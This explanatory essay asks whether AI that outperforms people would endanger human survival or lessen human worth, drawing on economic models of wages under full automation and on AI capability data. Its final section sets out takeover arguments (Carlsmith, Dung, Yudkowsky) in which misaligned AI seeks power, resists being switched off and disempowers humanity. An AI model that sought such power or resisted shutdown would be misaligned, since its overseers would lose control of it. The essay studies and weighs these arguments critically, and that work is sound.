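# If AI Outperforms People at Most Tasks: Human Survival and Human Worth

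## The two claims and the argument behind them

Outperforming AI means artificial intelligence (AI) systems that do most human tasks better or more cheaply than people do. No such systems exist yet, but several large companies are spending heavily to build them, and this has revived an old worry. People tend to express it as a single thought, that once machines do nearly everything better, humanity is headed for extinction and it hardly matters anyway. This thought combines two claims, that outperforming AI would make humanity less likely to survive and that it would make human existence matter less.

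The survival claim is a forecast, so evidence about how firms treat workers they can replace, or about what AI systems do when nobody checks them, can make it more or less believable. That sort of evidence has little bearing on the worth claim, which is a moral judgement. Two people could agree on every fact about human life in the year 2100 and still disagree about whether those lives matter less than their great-grandparents' did.

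Either claim could be true without the other. Humanity could die out while mattering as much as it ever did, and that is why its extinction would be terrible. Anyone who finds the survival claim frightening is already assuming that the worth claim is false, or at least mostly false. The claims are still connected, because if the people who run governments and AI companies came to believe that human existence matters less, they would probably do less to protect it, even if that belief were false.

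### Four meanings of "value"

The word "value" causes much confusion because it can mean four things here. Market value is what others will pay for a person's work. Leverage is the influence people have over firms and states because those institutions need their work, taxes, votes or military service. Moral worth is the value a person has for their own sake, regardless of their usefulness to others. Felt worth is a person's sense that their life and efforts matter.

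A retired bus driver's market value has dropped to roughly nothing, because nobody pays her to drive any more. She has less leverage because she can't go on strike, but she still votes, so a government that cuts her pension runs a risk. Her felt worth could have risen or fallen, since some people thrive in retirement and others struggle badly. Almost nobody thinks her moral worth changed when she retired.

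AI that outperforms people would put pressure most directly on market value, and through it on leverage. It might well hurt felt worth too. It is much less obvious how it could affect moral worth at all, so the worth claim needs an argument that it would.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the reasoning has one shared premise and then forks.

1. AI systems come to do most of the tasks people do, better or more cheaply than people.

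The survival branch continues:

2. Firms and states then no longer need people's work, taxes or military service.
3. When nobody needs people, nobody powerful has a reason to keep them safe, and people lack the power to insist on it. *(The survival branch depends on this premise.)*
4. A population in that position is less likely to survive.
5. So humanity becomes less likely to survive.

The worth branch goes back to the shared premise:

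6. People then contribute nothing distinctive, because AI can supply whatever they supply.
7. Whatever contributes less matters less. *(The worth branch depends on this premise, which is the step from "less useful" to "less important".)*
8. So human existence matters less.

Premise 2 deliberately leaves out votes. A state needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers for practical reasons, and machines could in principle meet those needs. But a democratic government needs votes because the law requires them, and advances in AI alone would not remove that requirement. Someone would have to change the election laws or make them ineffective.

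Premise 3 makes two claims, one about reasons and one about power, and the branch's conclusion follows only if both are true. Being needed is only one reason for protection. People look after dying relatives, pets and old churches out of love, law, religion or habit. A well-aligned AI system, meaning one that does what people want, would keep people safe without needing them. People whom no employer wants could also still have power, because they could own the machines, command the police, or hold the legal right to switch a system off.

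A weaker version of premise 3 is much harder to deny. Being needed is one protection among several, and people who lose a protection are at more risk, other things equal. But other things would not be equal. AI good enough to replace most workers might also cure diseases or prevent wars that would otherwise have killed a great many people. "Less likely to survive" has to mean less likely than in a world without such AI, counting both the dangers it removes and those it adds.

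Premise 4 also depends on a mechanism that would kill everyone, because indifference to eight billion people would not be enough. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that people live all over the world and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so a process that wrecked every major institution would still need some further mechanism to kill all the survivors. They also reject the inference from intelligence to catastrophe, since a system can excel at mathematics or software while having little influence beyond the setting where people use it. The missing mechanism might be an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control against the will of the people they ought to serve, or it might be competition for land and energy.

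Premise 7 is different because it can't be tested with benchmark results or wage statistics. Much of its appeal comes from using "value" to mean first market value and then moral worth. Hardly anybody infers moral worth from market value when comparing two people. A surgeon earns more than a cleaner and may be far harder to replace, but a court does not treat the cleaner's murder as a lesser crime.

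A more careful version of the premise concerns the species rather than individuals. One could argue that humanity matters partly because it is the only thing known to do science or write symphonies, and that AI would end this uniqueness. This has some force as a point about humanity's place in history. But losing that distinction is not the same as people losing their worth, and the argument still has to explain how a claim about the species applies to each person's life. Defenders of human dignity go further and deny that worth ever rested on ability.

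### Butler, Wiener and Good

Parts of this argument are older than the computer. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, published "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, groups it with *Frankenstein* as an expression of the fear that creations will turn against their makers, but the future Butler described was oddly comfortable. Machines would evolve until people stood to them as horses and dogs stand to people, but they would depend on people and so treat them kindly. Butler still urged his readers to destroy the machines. His reasoning is the reverse of the survival claim, because being needed keeps people safe. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, wrote about market value.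 In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) he called the automatic machine the economic equivalent of slave labour, and reasoned that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept its conditions. The British statistician I. J. Good went furthest, in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. In the passage that Burden reproduces, Good called it "the last invention that man need ever make", on condition that it stayed docile enough to explain how people could control it. Good opened the same paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, which is the opposite of the survival claim.

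### Extinction, disempowerment and existential catastrophe

Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A disaster that killed billions and left survivors would not count.

Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to command resources or influence outcomes. This wording comes from a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues on gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step replacement of people in the economy, culture and the state. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) presents this definition alongside a three-way division by the philosopher Adam Bales. Domination is when AI systems actively exercise power over people, incapacitation is when they undermine people's power to get what they want, and disenfranchisement is when they play the key part in deciding humanity's future.

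Existential catastrophe is the widest of these terms. It covers any outcome that permanently destroys humanity's future potential or drastically cuts it down. Sienicki and Sienicki divide it into three endpoints: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors can never recover, and permanent disempowerment. The endpoints can overlap, so the overall event is their union:

$$E = E_{\text{bio}} \cup E_{\text{civ}} \cup E_{\text{agency}}$$

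The probability of existential catastrophe is therefore at least as high as the probability of extinction, and may be a lot higher. Anyone quoting a figure for "AI risk" should say which of the two probabilities they mean.

They also split the probability by route. Let $C$ stand for a civilisation-scale disaster that AI brings about, and let $Q$ be the chance of avoiding all three endpoints if that disaster happens. Then

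$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1 - Q) + P(E \text{ without } C)$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the chance of such a disaster is 10%, and the chance of coming through it with survival, civilisation and human influence all recoverable is 80%. The disaster route then adds two percentage points to the total risk. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that people slide into permanent disempowerment without any disaster. The total is then 7%, and five of those seven points involve no disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate any of these quantities. They argue that nobody may leave out the chance of disempowerment without a disaster unless they give grounds for setting it to zero.

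People can survive, and even live well, while disempowered. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a humanity that stays numerous and materially prosperous but permanently loses meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. Similarly, an adult under full legal guardianship may have a warm house, good meals and a large bank balance, but no right to sell the house, spend the money or move to another town.

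Chin and colleagues give a way to describe the in-between cases. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they stress that it comes in levels. On that definition, a population might keep control over dinner, friendships and hobbies after losing it over laws, energy and the direction of research. Chin and colleagues add that disruption alone can make people lose control, even if no AI system gains it.

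Handing over decisions does not by itself amount to any of this. Passengers let a pilot fly the plane, and savers let a fund manager pick the shares, but both can take their business elsewhere. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. That is hard to prove, since failing to recover influence by a particular date does not show that it has gone for good.

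Under these definitions, the survival branch's claim that people lack the power to insist on their own safety already describes disempowerment. The argument therefore reaches disempowerment well before extinction, and it could easily stop there, in which case someone who checked only whether humans were still alive would count the outcome as a success.

### How far AI outperforms people in December 2026

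The shared premise, that AI does most of what people do better or more cheaply, is not true yet. It is closest to true for some kinds of computer work, and AI research is unusually well measured. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the coding agents its researchers use, which are AI systems that carry out programming work over many steps. OpenAI estimates that in October these agents, without help, completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models.

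OpenAI cautions that researchers may have learned to hand over the jobs that agents do well, in which case part of the rise reflects better delegation. The 46% success rate also does not show that an agent beats a person, because nobody gave people the same tasks. The evidence that agents cost less is stronger. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the median researcher's agent use as $2,400 a day at list prices, and average running time as 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day. Dividing a median by an average is crude, but it suggests roughly $400 for an eight-hour agent workday, well under a researcher's daily pay at a leading lab.

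The same report also bears on whether firms would still need people. OpenAI surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Respondents didn't have to act on their answers, however, and the trade would still leave 60% of the team. The researchers OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' judgement, and they credited humans with the sampled ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's agent Codex had helped generate key insights. One researcher had "no confidence" that humans would keep their advantage in ideas.

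Anthropic, a rival lab, uses a different measure: the share of its AI research and development work that its Claude models led, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic says this share, which The Rundown AI also reports, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The measure relies partly on ratings that Claude produced.

Open-ended research, where nobody specifies the task in advance, has been harder for AI agents. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* found that it is still a challenge for leading agents, although the researchers call their findings tentative and are working on a larger sample and tests of newer models.

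AI lags further behind in physical work. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis on 25 November 2026, reports the results of putting language models in charge of a simulated humanoid robot. Each model got five practice runs at each of ten household and light industrial tasks, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted each task in ten new scenes. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, including every attempt at playing a toy piano and adding on an abacus. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with a single sock or shirt in the washing machine.

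Language models now hold the top two places in the Robot Intelligence Index, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), published by Playground, the company that compiles the index, says that robots are still slow and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the best system can complete 43% of the tasks at least four times in five. The share was 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that. Playground projects that, if the recent pace holds, the best system will manage about 90% of the hardest tasks on one prominent test with real robots by late 2027, taking minutes over each and costing roughly $12 a time.

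## Economic models of human work when machines can do all of it

Even if AI systems and robots eventually became better than people at every job, many economists would still expect people to find paid work because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. The English economist David Ricardo set it out in 1817 to explain trade between countries, but it applies equally to a person and a machine.

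Take one of each, and let them make only chairs and bread.

| | Chairs in a day | or loaves in a day | Loaves lost per chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Person | 4 | 8 | 2 |

The machine is faster than the person at both baking bread and making chairs. But it gives up ten loaves for each chair it makes, while the person gives up only two. If a chair trades for between two and ten loaves, both sides do better when the person makes chairs and the machine bakes. At five loaves a chair, the person can trade a day's work of four chairs for 20 loaves, instead of baking eight. The machine's owner gets four chairs for 20 loaves, instead of giving up 40 to have the machine make them. This would hold even if the machine were a million times faster at both jobs, since it would still give up ten loaves for every chair.

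In the Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith gives an example of how people could keep jobs that AI does better. Suppose a certain amount of computing capacity produces $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor and $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using that capacity for medicine produces $1,000 less than using it for engineering, so the human does the medical work. Smith thinks most people could keep well-paid jobs this way, though he doesn't promise it. The outcome depends on a constraint that limits AI but not people. A shortage of chips would meet that condition, but a shortage of energy would not, because people need energy too, and the owners of AI might bid up its price until ordinary people couldn't afford food. Smith expects governments to prevent that, and he favours legal limits on data centres.

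### What comparative advantage leaves out

The person in the example ends up with 20 loaves, but the argument doesn't show whether that is enough to live on. As *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes, Ricardo's principle is about who should do which task, "not what anyone gets paid". Comparative advantage already applies to everyone alive, yet about a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished and a billion there can't afford a healthy diet.

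The principle does guarantee that people who trade by choice end up no worse off than they would be on their own. In the example, that minimum is eight loaves, but baking them takes a field and an oven. Suppose the person rents the field, and the rent rises from two loaves a day to 50 because somebody wants to put a data centre there. The person can't go back to baking. Selling chairs for 20 loaves still beats doing nothing, so trade still brings a gain, but 20 loaves won't pay for anywhere to live.

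*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* traces this to Ricardo's assumption that both parties own themselves and can decline to trade, as horses never could. If England had conquered Portugal, its ruler would still have wanted the Portuguese to do whatever they did most efficiently, but whether the Portuguese benefited would have depended on the ruler.

### Restrepo's model

A full answer needs a model of the whole economy in which wages and prices adjust. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) provides one. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, wrote the paper for a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation.

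He starts by assuming that either people or compute can do any kind of work:

$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

Here $X$ is the amount of some kind of work done, $L$ is the human labour used, $Q$ is the compute, and $\alpha$ is how much compute it takes to match one unit of human labour. Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as arriving when $\alpha$ is finite for every kind of work. This covers more jobs than AI that outperforms people at most tasks, but it doesn't require the machine to be cheaper than a person, and the compute for some jobs might be ruinously expensive. He includes even therapy, because he thinks a big enough team of superhuman AI therapists, available at any hour, could make up for the missing human touch, though at a price. He also assumes that total compute keeps growing without limit.

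Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work, which a growing economy can't do without, and supplementary work, which can stay fixed without holding back growth. If the amount of bottleneck work stays fixed while everything else expands, its price climbs without limit. Likely examples are food production, energy production and national security. He suggests that supplementary work includes crafts, hospitality, customer support, judging court cases and perhaps academic economics.

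His central result is that machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work. If only people farmed, more compute would multiply the output of everything else by ten, then by a hundred, while the harvest stayed the same size. Because $\alpha$ is finite, food would eventually become expensive enough to justify using compute to grow it, however inefficiently. Some supplementary work may stay with people forever, because it never becomes valuable enough to justify the compute.

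After that, labour and compute add up instead of multiplying. Today a warehouse full of machinery produces very little with nobody to run it. In the AGI economy, in the simplest case where all work is bottleneck work, total output is

$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_s \mathrm{CEU}_s H_s\right)$$

where $Q$ is now all the compute in the economy, $A$ is the output from one unit of it, $H_s$ is the number of people with skill $s$, and $\mathrm{CEU}_s$, short for compute-equivalent units, is the compute it takes to replace one of them at the most compute-hungry work they can do. A worker then earns $A \times \mathrm{CEU}_s$, the value of the compute that hiring them saves. People in supplementary jobs that machines have left alone earn less than their replacement would cost, since otherwise firms would replace them.

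One of OpenAI's coding agents costs roughly $400 a workday and can't yet fully replace a researcher. If it could, no researcher could charge more than that for the same work.

### Why Ricardo's principle does not prevent this

Restrepo argues that comparative advantage does not rule out a world where machines do all the essential work. The claim that it does assumes both sides must specialise, which Restrepo considers a misreading of Ricardo, because only one country needs to specialise in Ricardo's original two-country example. A big enough country makes both goods, and its own costs then set the price.

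If the chair-maker's economy has a thousand machines instead of one, their owners want far more than four chairs a day, so some of the machines have to make chairs too. A machine gives up ten loaves for each chair it makes, so the price of a chair settles at ten loaves. The person still makes only chairs and now earns 40 loaves a day for four of them, twice as much as before. A machine could make those four chairs in a twenty-fifth of a day, or bake 40 loaves in the same time. The person's wage therefore equals the value of the machine time needed to do the same work, as in Restrepo's model.

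The person does well from the trade. But the thousand machines bake the equivalent of a million loaves, and 40 loaves is 0.004% of that total. Adding more machines shrinks the percentage without changing the 40 loaves.

In Smith's example, the human doctor does a fifth as much in an hour as the compute, so once some compute has moved into medicine, she can earn at most a fifth of what that compute costs. Smith argues, against people who expect AI to become very cheap, that a richer society would keep finding better uses for it, so its opportunity cost would keep rising. If he's right, the most the doctor can earn would keep rising too. In Restrepo's basic model, the value of a unit of compute levels off at $A$, so the doctor's pay also levels off.

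### How small the labour share could get

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. In Restrepo's model it can be no larger than human computing power as a fraction of all computing power:

$$\text{labour share} \leq \frac{H}{Q + H}$$

Here $H$ is the compute it would take to replace everybody. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between $10^{16}$ and $10^{18}$ operations per second. Taking the middle value, $10^{17}$, and 8 billion people gives $H = 8 \times 10^{26}$. With total AI compute of $10^{27}$ operations per second, the bound is

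$$\frac{8 \times 10^{26}}{10^{27} + 8 \times 10^{26}} \approx 44\%$$

With $10^{30}$ it is about 0.08%.

The first of these figures is very sensitive to the estimate for the brain. It would be about 7% if the brain performs $10^{16}$ operations per second, and about 89% if it performs $10^{18}$. Both figures also assume far more computing power than exists now. In January 2026 the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of over 15 million Nvidia H100 processors, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). An H100 performs roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second, which puts the total at around $1.5 \times 10^{22}$. Reaching $10^{27}$ would take 16 doublings, and reaching $10^{30}$ would take another ten.

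Those chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power. At the same efficiency, $10^{27}$ operations per second would take more than 600 terawatts, while humanity uses about 20 terawatts in total today. Chips will get more efficient, but a thirtyfold gain may not come without effort. Until it does, an economy on that scale would compete with people for energy.

Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that the American labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, and estimates that lowering it further through more automation would raise average wages, though some sectors would lose out. Wages also keep rising in Restrepo's extension of his own model to science, though more slowly than the rest of the economy. When AI also does research, technology keeps improving, and in his equation for output, better technology multiplies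 what a worker adds as well as what compute adds.

### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. His proof imagines moving a representative 1% of workers into a "no-AGI zone", where they work exactly as people did before. They would produce 1% of the old wage total, and the rest of the economy would lose their contribution, which in a competitive market equals 1% of the new wage total. If the old total were higher, the move would raise output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so the new total must be at least as high as the old one.

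This claim is about the total, so some workers can still lose badly while others gain. The outcome depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, wages adjust gradually and the total keeps rising. If compute is plentiful and firms are only waiting for better algorithms, a breakthrough can eliminate a whole line of work at once. Wages for a skill always drop when machines learn the last task that required it, because workers with that skill have no other such task to move to.

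The proof also holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in the zone would need land and energy, and if those are scarce too, they would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. Restrepo concedes that the argument then no longer holds, but he expects the damage to be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of both. He adds in a note that even in the worst case, wages and rents combined would still rise. That would help a farmer who owns her fields, but her tenant's wages could still fall while the rent rises.

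### Objections to the model

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) respond to the paper in *Discussion*. They doubt that compute could replace athletes, since people watch sport for the human struggle. They admit this doesn't undermine the main result, that the economy can outgrow human labour if machines can do enough of the work, even if people keep some jobs. Their more serious objections are to the mathematics. The model assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the labour and compute gives twice the output, but rare earth minerals could break this assumption. The model applies the same assumption to people's tastes, but people change what they buy as they get richer, moving towards healthcare, education and entertainment, for example. Some people also want work for its own sake, and full automation would take that away.

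They are much less sure than Restrepo that workers come out ahead. His proof starts from an economy with no automation, but today's is already partly automated, so the proof doesn't show whether wages would rise or fall from here. They also point out that the model assumes workers are paid what their work adds to output, while the owners of AI might become powerful enough to pay them less.

Their last objection is that compute may not keep growing. Yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% around 2000 to 4% by 2015–2018. They also cite an analysis of jobs that computer vision could already do, in which people stay cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halves every year. That rate of decline looks too cautious for language models at least. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* reports that the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, the model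 behind the original ChatGPT, fell 280-fold in two years, or about seventeenfold a year.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies instead that people "will indeed be missed". If AI agents do more and more work that nobody checks, some of it will look useful but be worthless, and the economy will fill up with this worthless work. People would therefore stay essential for choosing goals, verifying results and taking legal responsibility when the results are wrong. This seems right for the near future. In the long run, people will be essential for verification only if machines can't do it at any price, and Restrepo assumes that no such work exists. Legal responsibility is more likely to remain with people, since a law can require a human name on a document regardless of what machines can do.

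### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, get a much grimmer result. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to perform them, and a frontier of automation moves up the ranking over time. Machines can do everything below the frontier and people can do everything. What happens to wages depends on a race between the frontier and the building of new capital, meaning machines, factories and chips. Labour stays scarce, and earns more than capital does, as long as

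$$\frac{K}{L} > \frac{\Phi}{1 - \Phi}$$

where $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour and $\Phi$ is the fraction of tasks that machines can do. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the tipping point comes when machines can do 10/11 of all tasks, or about 91%. Past that, there are too few human-only tasks to go round. People spill over into jobs that machines also do, and earn what a machine earns.

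In one example with that ratio, wages rise faster and faster until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before the tipping point. Rising pay today is therefore weak evidence about pay after full automation.

Korinek and Suh simulate four paths:

| Scenario | What machines learn to do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never all of them | Grow with output, at about 2% a year |
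| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | A great deal quickly, with a long tail they never reach | Collapse, then start recovering around year nine |

In the baseline AGI scenario, output eventually grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat. A wage "collapse" here means a fall to the level that capital earns, which in the simulation is a little over a third of the starting wage.

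This can be reconciled with Restrepo's theorem because the two analyses start from different points. In Korinek and Suh's equations, the wage with full automation is the same as the wage with no automation. In between, it rises while machines make people more productive but can't yet replace them, and then it falls back. Restrepo compares the two ends and finds no drop in wages. Korinek and Suh start from somewhere near the middle, where a worker today would start, and find a steep fall.

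How steeply wages would fall is disputed. The economist Philip Trammell, in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, calls their estimate of the final wage "misguided". They fitted a formula to the present economy, then raised one parameter until machines replaced people perfectly, while holding another fixed. Holding something else fixed would have been just as reasonable and could have given almost any answer. Trammell says he confirmed with Korinek that nothing in particular justifies their choice. In his own analysis, full automation reliably lowers wages if machines are perfect substitutes for people and a shortage of something like land limits the whole economy. If machines are good but imperfect substitutes and nothing else is scarce, wages rise. Even without scarce land, he adds, wages could fall if investors stopped buying the tools that make people productive and bought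 robots instead. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) agrees that income from work can survive near-full automation, provided that technology or new capital makes the remaining workers productive enough.

Korinek and Suh also consider how wages could avoid a collapse or recover from one. If AI speeds up research enough, wages can recover and rise with everything else. Society might also reserve some jobs for people, such as priest or judge, and enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep labour scarce. Or a government could slow automation down. In the baseline AGI scenario, a planner who starts slowing automation in year 14 keeps wages growing exponentially. This sacrifices little output at first, but eventually almost all the output the economy could have produced.

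### Wages against subsistence

None of this settles whether wages would cover food. Before the Industrial Revolution, when pay dropped below what people needed to stay alive, some died, workers became scarce and pay recovered. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that AGI would remove this lower limit on wages. If machines can do the same work, the lowest possible wage depends on the cost of running a machine, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person.

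The argument depends on the scarcity of land and energy. Suppose output depends on labour, capital and land, with a tenth of income going to landowners, and suppose labour (now including machines) and capital both double while land stays fixed. Under the standard formula that the essay uses, wages fall by about 7%. After a thousandfold expansion, they have halved. The essay acknowledges that better technology could offset this slow decline for a long time, and it predicts that wages will hold up or rise for many years. But technology can't improve forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about $10^{129}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress runs out, scarce land and energy would push wages down. The essay's guess is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within a century.

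Those odds are one forecaster's judgement, and the 20-year figure looks high given the mechanism, unless machines multiply much faster than the factories and railways they would work with. Two hosts of the economics podcast Empiricrafting were less pessimistic. When they discussed Restrepo's paper, one put the chance of higher real wages a century after AGI at 71%, and the other was agnostic. Models of the next few years show smaller effects. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, pay in office and other thinking jobs is 11.5% lower by 2030 than it would have been without AI, while the economy is 32% larger.

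Land prices also depend on whether people spend more or less in total on automated goods as those goods get cheaper. If they spend less, they have more money to bid for things like housing, and rents rise. If they buy so much more that they spend more overall, rents fall. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) works this out formally. A flat could therefore cost more than most people earn even if software and clothes were almost free.

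Low wages would not necessarily mean poverty, because people have other sources of income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that wages will collapse, perhaps below subsistence, but that investments and other income will still leave most people much better off. They run Mechanize, a company that sells technology to automate work, so they have an interest in promoting this optimistic forecast. Investment income would make up for lost wages for anyone with a decent pension fund. Everyone else would depend on governments or charities, and in practice on the people who control them.

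### What remains of people's market value

There is little dispute that the labour share falls towards zero once automation goes far enough. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* finds this result in every standard model. The exception it considers is that people might treat human work as a luxury and want more and more of it as they get richer. An hour of human work would still be worth something as long as compute costs something, but the models differ on whether it would be worth more than it is today or less than a meal.

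These models all assume that owners keep what they own and that nobody uses force. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) states explicitly that a human economy could continue alongside a booming AI economy, though as a shrinking share of the total, as long as the AI respects human property rights. Restrepo's no-AGI zone needs the same protection, because its members must be free to leave and to keep what they take with them. No result about wages applies to people whose land others can seize.

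Even with secure property, the economy could stop depending on people's work, a change that wages don't show. Restrepo writes that if half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse. In his AGI economy, labour only adds to what compute produces, so if every worker stopped, output would fall only by the labour share. With compute at $10^{27}$, that could still be as much as 44%, enough for a strike to do serious damage. At $10^{30}$ it would be less than 0.1%, and people, in Restrepo's words, "would not be missed".

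## Arguments about whether superior AI would leave people alive

The economic models of wages assume that nobody seizes what people own. The takeover argument is a reason to doubt this. According to this argument, capable AI systems with goals of their own would try to take control from people, because control helps with almost any goal.

### The takeover argument

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set the argument out in six premises while working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He had in mind AI systems that beat the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They would also make and carry out plans, and they would understand what power over people would let them do. Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, and he gave each a rough probability:

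1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
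5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The six probabilities multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His first two premises look much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021, since companies already sell AI agents that carry out long tasks. Setting both to 100% and keeping the other four unchanged gives about 10%.

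All six premises could be true without anybody dying, because people can survive disempowerment.

In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung (2024) turned the same worry into a deductive argument that AI will disempower humanity by 2100. The first premise is that humanity will be able to build AI capable of doing this. The second is that if humanity can build such AI, somebody will. The third is that if somebody does, some of it will be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from its designers' goals. The fourth is that this misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity. The conclusion follows almost automatically, because Dung calls an AI "capable" of something only if it would succeed when it tried. Anyone who thinks the conclusion is false has to reject at least one premise, but slight doubts about each premise are enough to doubt that the argument succeeds.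 Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, is committed to only a 41% chance that all four are true.

Both versions rely on the idea that power helps achieve most goals. An AI system trying to prove theorems or make paper clips can do more with more computers, and it can do nothing if somebody switches it off. Carlsmith thinks this would make losing control of AI different from other industrial accidents, such as a spill of radioactive waste, because the AI would look for ways to stop the cleanup.

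### Ability without a motive

An AI system that is better than people has the means to harm them, but its ability doesn't give it a reason to do so. In the takeover argument, the reason comes from goals that leave out human welfare. A system that outperformed everyone at everything and did what people wanted would be no more likely to take over than a less capable system with the same goals.

People who think superior ability would be enough to give AI control over human survival often point to chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a cleverer species. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but weak. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled their fate. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, while people can shape the AI systems they build, though perhaps not well enough.

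AI systems could also gain power without people losing theirs. For example, an AI system could earn a fortune without emptying anyone's bank account. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will gain a great deal of power and asks whether this would disempower people. He concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting AI to become that powerful is still speculative.

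The step from wanting power to seizing it is also open to challenge. A critic who debated Dung on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that trade, compromise and the courts are usually better ways to get things than violence. Economic models of war typically assume that the two sides care nothing for each other, but they still don't predict that war is the norm, because war destroys things the two sides could have divided. Dung replied that a single, well-coordinated agent, AI or human, would plausibly try to take control if it had enough power and no concern for anyone else. He conceded that the outcome is hard to predict if the agent is less unified or cares about others a little.

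Another participant in the debate argued that people might accept a fair peace deal with AI systems today but would have no way of knowing whether the systems would keep to it after becoming much stronger. This participant expected people to end up as "almost pure consumers" and noted that groups who consume without producing have often lost their property or their lives.

### The sunlight argument

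Some people hope that AI systems would have no use for Earth because the solar system is so large. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), attacks this idea in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He imagines superintelligences, meaning AI systems far beyond human ability, surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. To keep Earth alive, they would have to leave a gap for its sunlight. The share of the Sun's output that would pass through the gap is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit:

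$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{(6.4 \times 10^6)^2}{4 \times (1.5 \times 10^{11})^2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

Here $R$ is Earth's radius and $d$ is its distance from the Sun, both in metres. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with $170 billion, for $77. Losing $77 would make no difference to Arnault's life, but he still wouldn't send it to a stranger.

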